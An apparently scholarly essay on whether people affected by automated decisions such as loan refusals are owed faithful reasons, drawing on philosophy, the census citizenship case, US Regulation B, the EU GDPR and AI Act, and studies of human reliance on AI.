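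In a footnote, they allow that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. This exception weakens the analogy more than they acknowledge. If only the quality of the reasons counted, a well-argued ruling from a bribed judge would stand. One possible reason it should not is that the judge may have distorted the facts, which the appeal court takes on trust. Another is that the losing side was entitled to a judge who was listening. Both reasons apply, to a lesser degree, to the former prosecutor, whose leanings would most affect the assessment of witnesses, where the appeal court defers to the trial judge.

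Courts have practical reasons not to investigate such leanings. A judge's mind is hard to inspect, and appeals would drag on if every losing party could demand an inquiry into it. These reasons are much weaker for a scoring system, because anyone with access can change one fact in the file and run the system again.

### Tom's place in the queue

Babic and colleagues also imagine Tom, who needs a kidney and finds that an opaque system has put him low in the queue. They argue that a list of SHAP values would not help him and that he needs moral reasons for his place, such as how urgently he needs a kidney, how likely a transplant is to succeed, and how many good years it would give him compared with other patients. Some reasons may not concern consequences. For example, a society might hold that race and religion should never be considered, however useful they would be.

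In an extreme version of the case, the hospital ranks 100 patients. The first 50 are white, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The other 50 are healthy Black patients in their twenties, including Tom at number 57. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, but they add that someone might defend the result as the outcome of a neutral procedure if the hospital had flipped coins.

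That defence depends on how the hospital made its decision. The hospital could appeal to the fairness of a random draw only if it had held one, and a fair draw would put all 50 white patients first about once in 10²⁹ attempts. The ban on using race also concerns how the decision was made, because it restricts what a decision may be based on. Finding good reasons for Tom's place afterwards therefore cannot confirm that a system obeys the ban.

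### Who writes the justification?

Babic and colleagues doubt that machines should write the justifications. They argue that the facts in a model's training data cannot determine which moral principle should come first. A model might learn what most people consider right, but a whole population can approve of something as wrong as slavery. Their objection would still apply if a language model wrote a persuasive paragraph about Tom, because they don't want to leave the choice between competing values to a machine.

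So a person has to give the reasons, and it matters which person. An official whose only job is to write the letters starts from the system's answer and looks for the best case for it. A competent writer could defend most places in a kidney queue by choosing among need, age, waiting time and the chance of success. But a reviewer who can move Tom up the queue has to ask whether the reasons support place 57 before she signs. If she lets the place stand because of those reasons, they become her motivating reasons. The letter then truthfully explains why Tom is still at number 57, even if the system put him there for some other reason.

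Babic and colleagues' own account of why people should get justifications favours the reviewer. They think sensitive decisions and the distribution of scarce resources particularly call for justification, while for many lesser decisions people might have to apply for one. The purposes of justification include checking power, by making the decision-maker say something that others can attack, and showing respect for people who may not get what they need. Babic and colleagues reject justifications that only placate people, and say that a misleading account is a worse justification to the extent that it misleads. An official who defends whatever the system produces would be doing much of what they reject.

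In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) also focuses on the decision rather than the decider. When Robbins's daughter hits her brother, she has to explain herself, but when she suddenly starts dancing, "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Robbins thinks it is as strange to require AI to be explicable in general as it would be to require this of children, because the requirement would rule out useful AI systems whose decisions need no explanation. One such system listens to emergency calls and detects cardiac arrest about 30 seconds faster than human operators on average. It is right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the operators. If it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it, unless operators have come to depend on it.

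Babic and colleagues present their theory as a way of carrying out Robbins's proposal, but Robbins asks for more than they do. When a decision can cause harm, Robbins wants to know which considerations contributed to it. If the daughter says that her brother took her favourite toy, she gives the reason she acted on, and her parent can judge whether it was good enough.

Babic and colleagues give a similar example, in which a parent asks a child who has thrown a rock at a window why that seemed acceptable. They take the parent to be asking for normative reasons, not a description of how the child's arm moved. But the parent is also asking what the child was thinking, so a lawyer's clever defence of the throw would not answer the question.

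Robbins also imagines someone who makes the best available chess move because it leaves the board looking more balanced. Even though the move is good, nobody should take that player's advice about the next one.

Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones, and that such a person could write the acceptable ones into an ordinary program. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that need explaining, such as refusing loans. Babic and colleagues reply that people may know which considerations should count without knowing how much weight to give them. A law school could decide to look only at college grades and admissions test scores, then use machine learning to find the combination that picks out the most talented students. This is a good reply, but it works because the school has restricted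 what goes into the model and so knows what every decision rests on before the model makes any.

### Why judges should believe what they publish

The opposing case comes from legal theory. Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, argues that a court's decision is legitimate only if the judge meets three conditions. The judge must:

- believe that some reason is sufficient to justify the decision;
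- make that reason known to the people whom the decision governs;
- put forward only reasons that the judge believes are sufficient.

The argument starts from courts' power to use force. People who must obey a ruling, often without having chosen to go to court, can demand reasons that they could in principle understand and accept. Litigants also seem to want reasons. One federal appeals court offered them an immediate decision if they gave up a written opinion. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who sat on that court before joining the Supreme Court, reported that nobody had accepted the offer in her nearly five years there.

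This shows that judges should publish reasons, but not yet that they should believe them. The legal philosopher Martin Golding thought a judge's sincerity was irrelevant to whether a decision was justified, because justification depends on how well reasoned the decision is. Babic and colleagues hold a very similar position. Schwartzman grants that an insincere judge may give a sufficient reason and that a sincere one may fail to. But judges have only their own beliefs to go on when deciding whether a reason is sufficient, so a judge who offers reasons they consider inadequate is less likely to give adequate ones.

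Schwartzman also argues that published reasons let people find mistakes. Lawyers, scholars and higher courts can correct only the grounds they can see. If a judge decides on one ground and publishes another, critics may refute the published ground while the real one keeps shaping later rulings.

The two arguments apply to machines to different degrees. The argument about adequacy assumes a connection between believing a reason and its being a good one, and nobody has shown that this connection holds for language models, even if they have beliefs. The argument does apply to a lender's employee, who should not sign a letter citing debts without believing that debts of that size are enough for a refusal. The argument about correcting mistakes applies directly to machines, but it requires their explanations to be faithful rather than sincere. An auditor cannot fix a system's reliance on postcodes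 if every letter cites debts, even if the employee sincerely believes that the debts justify refusal.

### Sincerity without the whole truth

Schwartzman also uses a story about Justice Lewis Powell of the US Supreme Court to show how little the principle demands. Powell privately said of a tax ruling drafted by Justice Harry Blackmun that he would have had a junior lawyer fired for writing it, but he signed it anyway. The court was also deciding *Bakke*, a case about affirmative action in university admissions, and Powell told a clerk that they didn't want to upset Blackmun. Powell broke the principle if he thought the ruling's reasoning was wrong, but complied with it if he thought the reasoning was sufficient and would only have preferred different grounds. Either way, his motive for signing seems to have been at least partly tactical, and the principle did not require him to reveal that.

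So a judge can sincerely give a reason that did not move the decision. In *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, Fallon (2017) distinguishes a narrow duty to avoid statements that judges believe are false or misleading from a broader duty of disclosure. The broader duty might cover weak points in a judge's legal reasoning and even the psychological influences on it. Only something like this broader duty would have required Powell to mention Blackmun's feelings. Schwartzman thinks such openness is often valuable but not necessary. Full disclosure might never end, and people given a reason that the judge believes is sufficient have no grounds for complaint.

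Other lawyers would require less sincerity from judges than Schwartzman does. Judge Richard Posner holds that judges often join opinions they disagree with. He thinks that if only consequences matter, the dishonesty is just one harm to weigh against others. Guido Calabresi, another judge, described *Bakke* as a subterfuge that spared the court from openly choosing between equality of opportunity and correcting past racial injustice. Judges have also feared that open disagreement would weaken their courts' authority. Schwartzman replies that these predictions are speculative. In 2000, for instance, a bitterly divided Supreme Court effectively settled the presidential election, and the studies available when Schwartzman was writing found no lasting loss of public confidence.

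Schwartzman leaves room for exceptions when the law is profoundly unjust. A judge may then have to choose between applying the law, openly rejecting it, resigning, and lying about what it requires. In *Sincerity and Reason-Giving*, Mathilde Cohen (2010) also considers when legal decision-makers may lie. A lender that conceals its use of postcodes could hardly claim such an exception.

Sincerity may also protect the relationship between people who exchange reasons. *Motive Matters*, an essay on liberal political theory, considers someone who opposes affirmative action simply because they dislike Black people. This person can still give respectable arguments, since reasonable people also oppose the policy. The essay distinguishes people whose disagreement is based on good reasons from people who merely offer good reasons for it. Arguing with the second kind of person is a waste of time, because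 they would still dislike Black people, and so oppose the policy, even if their argument were refuted. Similarly, if a lender's letter cites debts that had no effect on its decision, an applicant could prove the figure wrong and still not get the loan.

### Can an opaque instrument give public reasons?

A version of this dispute arises in science, where many researchers now use opaque models to classify data. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the widely held view that scientists who work together must trust one another, not just rely on one another, because nobody can check everything. Such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. A model cannot answer for its classifications, and the researchers who use it don't know how it made them.

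Uwe Peters responded that this argument makes internalist assumptions, roughly that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the person who holds it. In a reply that Peters quotes, Koskinen insists that someone must be able to describe the criteria behind individual classifications on request. She argues that post hoc explanations do not make this possible and so do not give other researchers a justifying reason. They also do not let anyone check whether the choices behind the classifications were morally and socially acceptable.

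Peters answers with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. The neuroradiologist supports her diagnosis by pointing to amyloid plaques in a particular region, describing her training on thousands of scans, and citing her record of accurate diagnoses. Colleagues would accept these as strong reasons, although neither she nor they can be sure that nothing else influenced her. If Koskinen's standard required certainty about that, nobody could trust any scientist. An opaque model can in principle come with the same kind of support: a map of the regions that mattered, details of its training, and its accuracy. Peters also thinks trust comes in degrees, so some uncertainty about a model need not rule out trusting it.

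Peters still requires an explanation to be not just plausible but faithful enough for what is at stake, and lists several ways for developers to test this. One is to check whether LIME and SHAP highlight the same factor, but both may have picked up something that is only correlated with the real one. Another is to run LIME on several models trained on the same data, but this may reveal more about the data than about the model in use. Masking or changing the highlighted factor is a better check because it tests the model directly. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends post-hoc methods on similar terms, provided that researchers treat the explanations as approximations and validate them rigorously.

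Peters also points out that science makes good use of deliberate distortions, such as frictionless planes in physics. But a physicist knows that the model leaves out friction and can add it back, whereas someone who reads "your debts are too high" doesn't know what the lender left out.

Each side is more convincing about a different use of the model. If the neuroradiologist points to plaques, her colleagues can look at the scan and judge the diagnosis for themselves, even if something else first caught her eye. A post hoc map can help them in the same way. But if a model sorts 100,000 scans, nobody will look at each one. Researchers then have to trust how the model classifies scans in general, and they need evidence that the highlighted features determine its classifications.

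### Two systems and one letter

The same difference appears in lending. Suppose a lender tests two scoring systems on its last 100 applicants. System A refuses everyone whose debt repayments take more than 40 per cent of their income. System B refuses everyone who lives in Eastside, a poor part of town. Thirty of the applicants have repayments above 40 per cent, and they are also the only ones who live in Eastside, so both systems refuse the same people. Whichever system it adopts, the lender plans to tell people it refuses, "Your debt repayments take up too much of your income."

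This is true of all 30 people, and it is a good reason to refuse them. An employee who thinks 40 per cent is a sensible limit could sign the letters sincerely. The two systems are equal on merit and sincerity, and differ only in that the letter is faithful to System A but not to System B.

By the time the next 100 people apply, a new housing development has brought better-off residents to Eastside, and some people with heavy debts have moved away:

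| Home and repayments | Applicants | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastside, above 40% | 15 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Eastside, 40% or less | 20 | Approve | Refuse |
| Elsewhere, above 40% | 15 | Refuse | Approve |
| Elsewhere, 40% or less | 50 | Approve | Approve |

The systems now disagree about 35 people. Anyone who used the letter to predict System B's decisions would be wrong about all 35, although the letter had fitted every earlier case. The same problem arises with the chess player who liked a balanced board.

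Babic and colleagues require a system to be reliable as well as justifiable, but System B's record on the first 100 applicants was identical to System A's. A good record, like a good result in a drug trial, supports confidence in new cases only if they resemble the old ones. If the lender had known that System B used postcodes, it could have foreseen that the record would not hold up if the people living in those postcodes changed. The lender would have discovered the use of postcodes by running a counterfactual test on a single old file.

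### When a good reason is enough

For one of the first 30 people, a good reason might be enough even if the lender used System B. Suppose she appeals, and a reviewer with the power to grant the loan reads her file without deferring to the score. The reviewer applies the 40 per cent limit and refuses her again. System B's use of postcodes no longer explains why she has no loan. The reviewer has given her the reason they acted on, and if the lender keeps to the limit, paying down her debts will get her a different answer. The appeal-court analogy fits this kind of case best.

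Reviewing appeals one at a time would not deal with the second group, however. If all 35 people whom System B refuses appealed, the reviewer would approve the 20 with low repayments and uphold the refusals of the 15 with high ones. Each of those 15 refusals rests on a good reason. But 15 people with equally heavy debts elsewhere in town have received loans, and they have no reason to appeal. A reviewer who saw only the appeals would therefore not notice that the lender is enforcing its limit only in Eastside. To detect the discrimination, she would have to compare the refusals with the approvals, as courts often do when they suspect a pretext, or find out what System B relies on.

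Babic and colleagues could accept much of this, since they want people to look at the overall pattern of outcomes and how a process works over time. They imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The hospital's principle holds up if the white patients are sicker, but it may not if the hospital's methods miss illness in Black patients. The hospital can tell which is true only by investigating what produced the refusals. Similarly, every refused applicant among the first 100 loan applicants was from Eastside. Heavy debts could explain this innocently, but that explanation is correct for System A and wrong for System B.

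Knowing which factors a system uses won't reveal every unfairness. Robbins mentions a program for identifying malignant moles that performs poorly on dark skin, even though it doesn't count skin colour for or against anyone. A list of its reasons would look fine, and only comparing its error rates across skin colours would show the problem.

The lender also chooses which system to use, and that choice affects everyone who applies. Normative reasons have to support the general rule as well as each result. The point about debts supports System A's rule, but it does not support refusing everyone in Eastside. Babic and colleagues may be right that a justification needs only normative reasons, but nobody can give the right reasons for a rule without knowing what the rule is.

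The first 30 people would have been refused under System A as well, so they lose nothing in the outcome, but System B may still wrong them. The lender judged them by where they live and told them that it judged them by how much they owe. In its letter, it invites them to dispute the figure or pay down the debts, but neither would make any difference. If Schwartzman is right that giving reasons respects people's ability to respond to them, the lender fails to respect that ability when it sends this letter. The failure is the lender's, since System B has no contempt for Eastside, and it is worse if the lender knew about the postcodes than if it never checked.

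The lender could avoid the deception by writing that its policy justifies refusing applicants whose repayments exceed 40 per cent, and that it does not know what produced the score. All 30 people could then check whether the reason applied to them. But a policy also covers people whose repayments fall below the limit. To follow it, the lender would have to overrule System B for every Eastside applicant with low repayments and every applicant elsewhere with high ones, in which case it might as well use System A.

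## What are people entitled to be told about an automated decision?

An applicant can insist only on the explanation the law requires, however candid the lender chooses to be. The law might require any reason at all, a reason good enough to support the refusal, or the reason that actually led to it. American judges faced this choice in a case about a human official whose stated reason was respectable.

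### The census question

Wilbur Ross, the US Secretary of Commerce, wanted the 2020 census to ask every household about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and campaign groups sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Department of Commerce v. New York* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2019).

The Court found that neither the Constitution nor the Census Act prevented Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross from adding a citizenship question to the census. The law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), describes his stated reason as "reasonable and reasonably explained". The justices still voted five to four to reject that reason because it seemed contrived.

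Ross said that Commerce had simply acted on a routine request for data from another department, but documents in the case showed that Commerce had gone to great lengths to get the Justice Department, or any other willing agency, to make that request. Commerce could hardly have wanted the citizenship question because of a request it had solicited itself. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the evidence "tells a story that does not match" Ross's explanation, as quoted in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019).

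Roberts accepted that agencies typically have unstated reasons as well as stated ones, and he did not require officials to reveal every motive. But Ross had given only one reason, and it appeared to be made up. The minister who taxes sugary drinks might therefore pass this test if she cared about child obesity as well as her husband's company. She would be in difficulty if her emails showed her looking for a health argument after she had decided on the tax.

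This is a stricter standard than merit alone, though it asks for less than the full openness some legal theorists want from judges. Roberts defended it by appealing to the purpose of review, arguing that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions" because courts and the public cannot usefully examine a reason officials invented for them (The Texas Tribune, *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold*, 2019). The dissenting justices feared that opponents of a policy would have a new way to challenge it purely as a pretext, according to Ballotpedia's *Department of Commerce v. New York*.

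The Court sent the matter back to the Commerce Department, which could have tried to give a better explanation. Five days later, the Justice Department announced that the census form would not include the question (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Commerce might have been able to add the question lawfully if it had been honest about its reasons.

### What a machine's record would contain

The census documents were useful because they showed what officials had done before they gave their reason. To check a lender's letter in the same way, a reviewer would need at least:

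- the applicant's file as it stood on the day of the decision;
- the exact version of the model, its settings and the lender's cut-off;
- the model's output, and any change that an employee made to it;
- a note of when and how the lender chose the reason in the letter.

With the first two items, the reviewer could run the file again, then change the debts or the postcode and see whether the result changed. No court could rerun Ross's decision with the Justice Department's request removed. If the lender used a language model, the record should also include the whole prompt, including any notes from colleagues, and the model's written reasoning. The final answer alone would often omit a hint that had influenced it. The reviewer might also need to run the prompt many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

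The reviewer would also need the emails and minutes from when the lender chose its system, because a log of calculations would not show what the lender was trying to do. An email asking for "something we can put in the letters" to cover a rule about postcodes would closely parallel Commerce's search for a willing agency.

### American lenders must name the factors they used

Private lenders in the United States, like the government agency in the census ruling, must give real reasons, in their case under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

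The official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may cite only factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. If a loan officer made the decision, the reasons must relate to what the officer reviewed. Lenders can use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, but according to the notes to the forms, reproduced by CustomsMobile, ticking a listed reason is not enough if the lender did not use that factor.

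So the rule requires lenders to disclose their actual reasons, whether or not those reasons are good. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so someone who reads "age of automobile" may not know whether the car was too old or too new.

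The lender that refuses everyone in Eastside and blames their debts would break this rule. That includes its letters to people whose debts were heavy enough to justify a refusal, because System B did not use debts in its decisions. The lender would have to cite the address instead.

Choosing the principal reasons is harder when several factors lowered the score. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. In the other, it compares them with the average for all applicants. Either way, the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 55:

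| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 34 | 14 |
| Debts | 10 | 22 | 12 | 20 | 10 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The main reason is debts under the first method and income under the second. Both factors lowered the score, so neither answer is false, but an applicant who saw only one of them might work on the wrong problem. Listing both would avoid this. Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, although according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help.

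Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network does not assign points to factors, so a lender would have to estimate each factor's contribution with a method such as SHAP, which can mislead people about what would change the score. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the first two, but similarity is hard to judge when no factor has points to compare. The commentary makes no exception for models that are too complex to understand, so a lender that cannot find out which factors produced a score cannot be confident that its letters are lawful.

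### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In European law, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

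For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost ten euros a month, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy.

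When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and gave her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that this information was false, since the actual assessment had led the phone company to refuse her a contract. Dun & Bradstreet had apparently explained a different result from the one behind the refusal.

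The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought Dun & Bradstreet should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this CK could demand, and whether she had to be able to verify that the decision was based on what the firm had told her.

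The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how the real assessment had reached its result, even if the process was complex. But a formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The diagram and 100,000 numbers from Lucie's bank would not meet that requirement.

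The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. A lender could give this kind of counterfactual explanation by writing, "If your debts had been £5,000 lower, we would have approved the loan", and a regulator could run the system to check this. However, several different changes might each have reversed the decision, and the lender could mention only the least embarrassing one. It must also make clear which personal data it used, so it could not lawfully conceal that it had used the address.

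The ruling gives CK a right to the real reason, but doesn't guarantee that she can verify it herself. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Some of the checking therefore falls to the regulator or court. This is still better for applicants than the Austrian rule that the Court overturned, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

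Under the GDPR, a firm must disclose the real reason for a decision even if it is a bad one. The Court saw this information mainly as a way for people to exercise their right to contest the decision. Once CK knows which factors counted against her, she can argue that they should not have been used.

### When does Article 86 apply?

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave a gap when a person makes the final decision with a computer's help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant to cover many such cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the person affected believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Those systems include most tools for assessing individuals' creditworthiness, although the trade association Leaseurope notes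 an exception for tools used to detect financial fraud.

Under Article 86, the person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It is less clear that this entitles them to the real reason for the decision. A lender might reply that the system supplied a credit score and that the main elements of the decision were the score and the cut-off. The applicant would learn that a machine was involved, but not what lowered their score.

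The European consumer organisation BEUC argues for a more demanding interpretation in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (BEUC, 2026), where the Court's reasoning about CK would apply to Article 86 as well. An explanation would then have to contain enough information for people to recognise a possible breach of their rights and complain about it. BEUC has asked for official guidelines that adopt this interpretation. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so applicants whom the GDPR protects would normally rely on the GDPR instead.

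It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. In July 2026, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed parts of the AI Act, but not Article 86 (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). The right therefore appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems such as credit scorers as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027. The amended Act does not specify how these dates fit together.

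Under the amendments, the Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed rules begin only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities that use such systems have until August 2030 to comply, but a private lender might argue that it can keep using an old system indefinitely without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Its applicants would still have GDPR rights if the system made the decisions alone.

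### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations because they have a right to what she calls informed self-advocacy. Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that this requires people to understand the rules well enough to pursue their goals, and to be able to hold someone to account for mistakes and unfairness afterwards. An applicant who knows that debts led to a refusal can pay them down before applying again. If the debts belong to somebody else, the applicant can have the file corrected.

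A false reason would undermine both, as the letters to people in Eastside did. Vredenburgh's argument therefore supports demanding faithful explanations, even if the lender had a good reason that it did not use. Related arguments appeal to people's autonomy, or to the need to check the power that AI systems give to those who use them. On these views, it matters that people can influence decisions about their lives, even if the outcomes would have been the same without their influence.

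In *No right to an explanation* (2025), Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg deny that there is a general right of this kind. MINT, a research group with which both are affiliated, summarises the paper in *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. According to that summary, they accept that explanations are sometimes important but object that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

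The lending cases show how each of these could be true. An applicant who gets the loan on the usual terms may not need an explanation. A lender with an opaque model may be unable to give an accurate one. And explaining refusals one at a time is a poor way to uncover discrimination like System B's, as the appeals from Eastside showed.

On the other hand, people often don't know what remedy they need until they see a reason. Someone who owes nothing and reads "your debts are too high" will realise that the file is wrong. If the lender had to correct files but not explain refusals, that person might never think to ask for a correction. Karlan and Kugelberg's position is also compatible with narrower rights, and existing laws are fairly narrow. Regulation B covers credit, and the European rules cover decisions with significant effects.

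### What people do with accurate systems

Some philosophers would give up explanations for better results. Alex London argues that hospitals should not prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one when nobody fully understands the disease, because the less accurate system will harm more patients. Buijsman also appeals to results in his reply. He argues that in most important decisions, a person sees the system's output and then decides, so an accurate system may not improve the decisions.

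In one experiment Buijsman cites, by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They gave an answer, saw the verdict of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could then change their minds. Each correct answer earned them extra money. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for people who had no help. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

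Telling people a system's accuracy has little effect on how often they agree with it. Yin and colleagues found that people agreed with a system 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. Seeing how the system performed had a somewhat larger effect. People agreed with it 85 to 90 per cent of the time after seeing it get everything right, and about 75 per cent of the time after seeing it get only 55 per cent right.

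Professionals can make the opposite mistake and trust a system too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess 44 job candidates using AI. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate, apparently because they made less effort, spending less time on each candidate and clicking on less of the material. In another study, 758 management consultants worked on business tasks, some with help from GPT-4. On a problem where the model lacked important context, the consultants who used it did 23 per cent worse than those who worked alone. A short training session on how to use the model made the drop larger, at 29 per cent compared with 16 per cent for users who had no training.

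These studies are strong evidence that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the final decisions. They are weaker evidence that explanations would improve those decisions. Someone who copied every verdict in the hotel experiment would have been right 86 per cent of the time, so a critic could conclude that we should remove the person instead of explaining the system. Buijsman accepts that there is no objection based on results to an opaque system that still leads to better results overall.

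The evidence on explanations is mixed. In several studies, showing people lists of important factors or counterfactuals improved their decisions little or not at all. It also did not help them predict what the system would do, so Buijsman concludes that these methods failed to make the systems understandable. That is a fair reading, so the studies do not show whether a better explanation would help.

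A few other studies are more encouraging. People relied less on wrong outputs when researchers designed the explanation to make a particular task easier to check. Spatola gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that provided either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it after its answers got worse.

The Court of Justice thought a counterfactual might be enough for CK, and the poor results for counterfactuals do not show that the court was wrong. The people in these studies were deciding when to trust a system, whereas CK wanted to know why a firm had turned her down and whether she could challenge it. Being told what would have changed the result might help her, even if it does little for an employee checking hundreds of files.

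### Leaving the machine out of the reason

Buijsman proposes that hospitals and lenders keep using opaque systems, but in ways that let a person explain the final decision without referring to the system. For example, one system for diagnosing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has it. The doctor can then justify the diagnosis from the test results. Likewise, in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system examined the images independently, and either could send a patient for more tests.

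The example closest to lending is a health insurer that lets an AI system screen its claims. The insurer automatically pays any claim that scores highly enough. An employee assesses the rest without help from the system, so someone can explain every rejection in their own words. Buijsman thinks the automatic payments need only be reliable, since nobody will want to contest them.

A lender could copy this arrangement, and the officer's reasons for refusing people would be faithful and open to challenge. However, the officer would know that the system had not approved these applicants, and that might make the officer harder on them. The arrangement could also hide discrimination. If the lender used System B for the first stage, everyone outside Eastside would get a loan automatically, including 15 people with heavy debts. The officer would apply the 40 per cent limit only to people in Eastside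 and refuse the 15 there who exceeded it. The officer would have a good reason for each refusal and would really have acted on it, but whether applicants had to meet the limit would still have depended on their postcode.

The insurer checks a sample of its automatic payments to keep the system accurate. A lender would also have to ask whether the people it approved automatically would have passed the officer's test.

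European and US law treat this arrangement differently. In Europe, a lender could argue that Article 22 does not cover the refusals, because a person made them. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary requires a lender to give reasons from both stages when a scoring system neither approves nor refuses an application and a person then turns it down. If System B's referrals counted as such cases, an applicant in Eastside would be entitled to learn about the address as well as the debts, and the lender would have to find out what its opaque system had relied on.

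## Can anyone be held to the reasons a machine gives?

When a lender's letter gives a reason for rejecting a loan application, the applicant may want to dispute the reason, or to pay off some debt and apply again. In either case, someone has to stand by what the letter said. The applicant knows whom to ask if a loan officer wrote it, but if a language model did, there may be no one who chose the words or is ready to defend them.

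Researchers cannot yet establish that a model believes what it writes. But if a reason could be credible because someone is accountable for it, an applicant might not need to know what the model believes.

### Reasons as commitments

The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment. Schlangen (2025), in a lecture on dialogue, quotes his view that to be committed to a claim is to have "a certain social status". Speakers have this status because other people treat them as having it.

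With the lender's letter, this would work roughly as follows:

1. By writing "your debts are too high", the lender commits itself to that claim and to what follows from it, such as that the same debts would count against a similar applicant.
2. The applicant can ask what entitles the lender to say so, and the lender then owes an answer, such as the figure it used and the limit it applies.
3. If the lender has no good answer, it must withdraw or qualify the claim, and other people may stop relying on what it says.

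Schlangen adds that a commitment exists only if breaking it can have consequences, which can range from mild annoyance to the loss of someone's freedom.

Some philosophers think Brandom asks too much of speakers. Katherine Hawley holds that people who assert something commit themselves to speaking truthfully, but not to justifying what they say. That commitment may be enough when a stranger tells us the time. But a refusal letter is supposed to justify the refusal, so it is reasonable to expect the lender to defend what the letter says.

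Chrisman, in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, distinguishes this kind of responsibility from sincerity. Speakers have expressive sincerity if they believe what they say, and discursive integrity if they take responsibility for it, which includes backing it up or modifying it when others disagree. Someone who meets every objection with "well, it's just my opinion" may be sincere but lacks discursive integrity. Chrisman also knows philosophers who will argue for a claim indefinitely without making clear whether they believe it.

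One of Chrisman's arguments for valuing integrity is that people often have no settled belief to be sincere about. Many people say that burning fossil fuels is causing dangerous climate change, but live as if it were not. There may be no fact about what they really think, yet they can still give their reasons and respond to objections. The same could be true of a language model. An applicant could challenge its claim about debts and see whether the claim survived, without settling whether the model has beliefs.

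Chrisman writes about political debate, where the main question is usually whether a claim is right, but the lender's letter also reports why the lender refused someone. In a footnote, Chrisman mentions Mark Lance's example of a politician who justifies his claims well and retracts them when he meets a good objection, but never acts on them. A lender could likewise defend its 40 per cent limit on debt repayments well while enforcing it only in Eastside.

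A lender is answerable for its stated reasons only if its later decisions follow them and it suffers some consequence when they don't. An applicant or regulator can check both conditions without knowing anyone's beliefs. This could give the applicant good grounds to accept that the lender will apply its stated limit from now on, but a counterfactual test is still needed to show that the limit was behind the original refusal.

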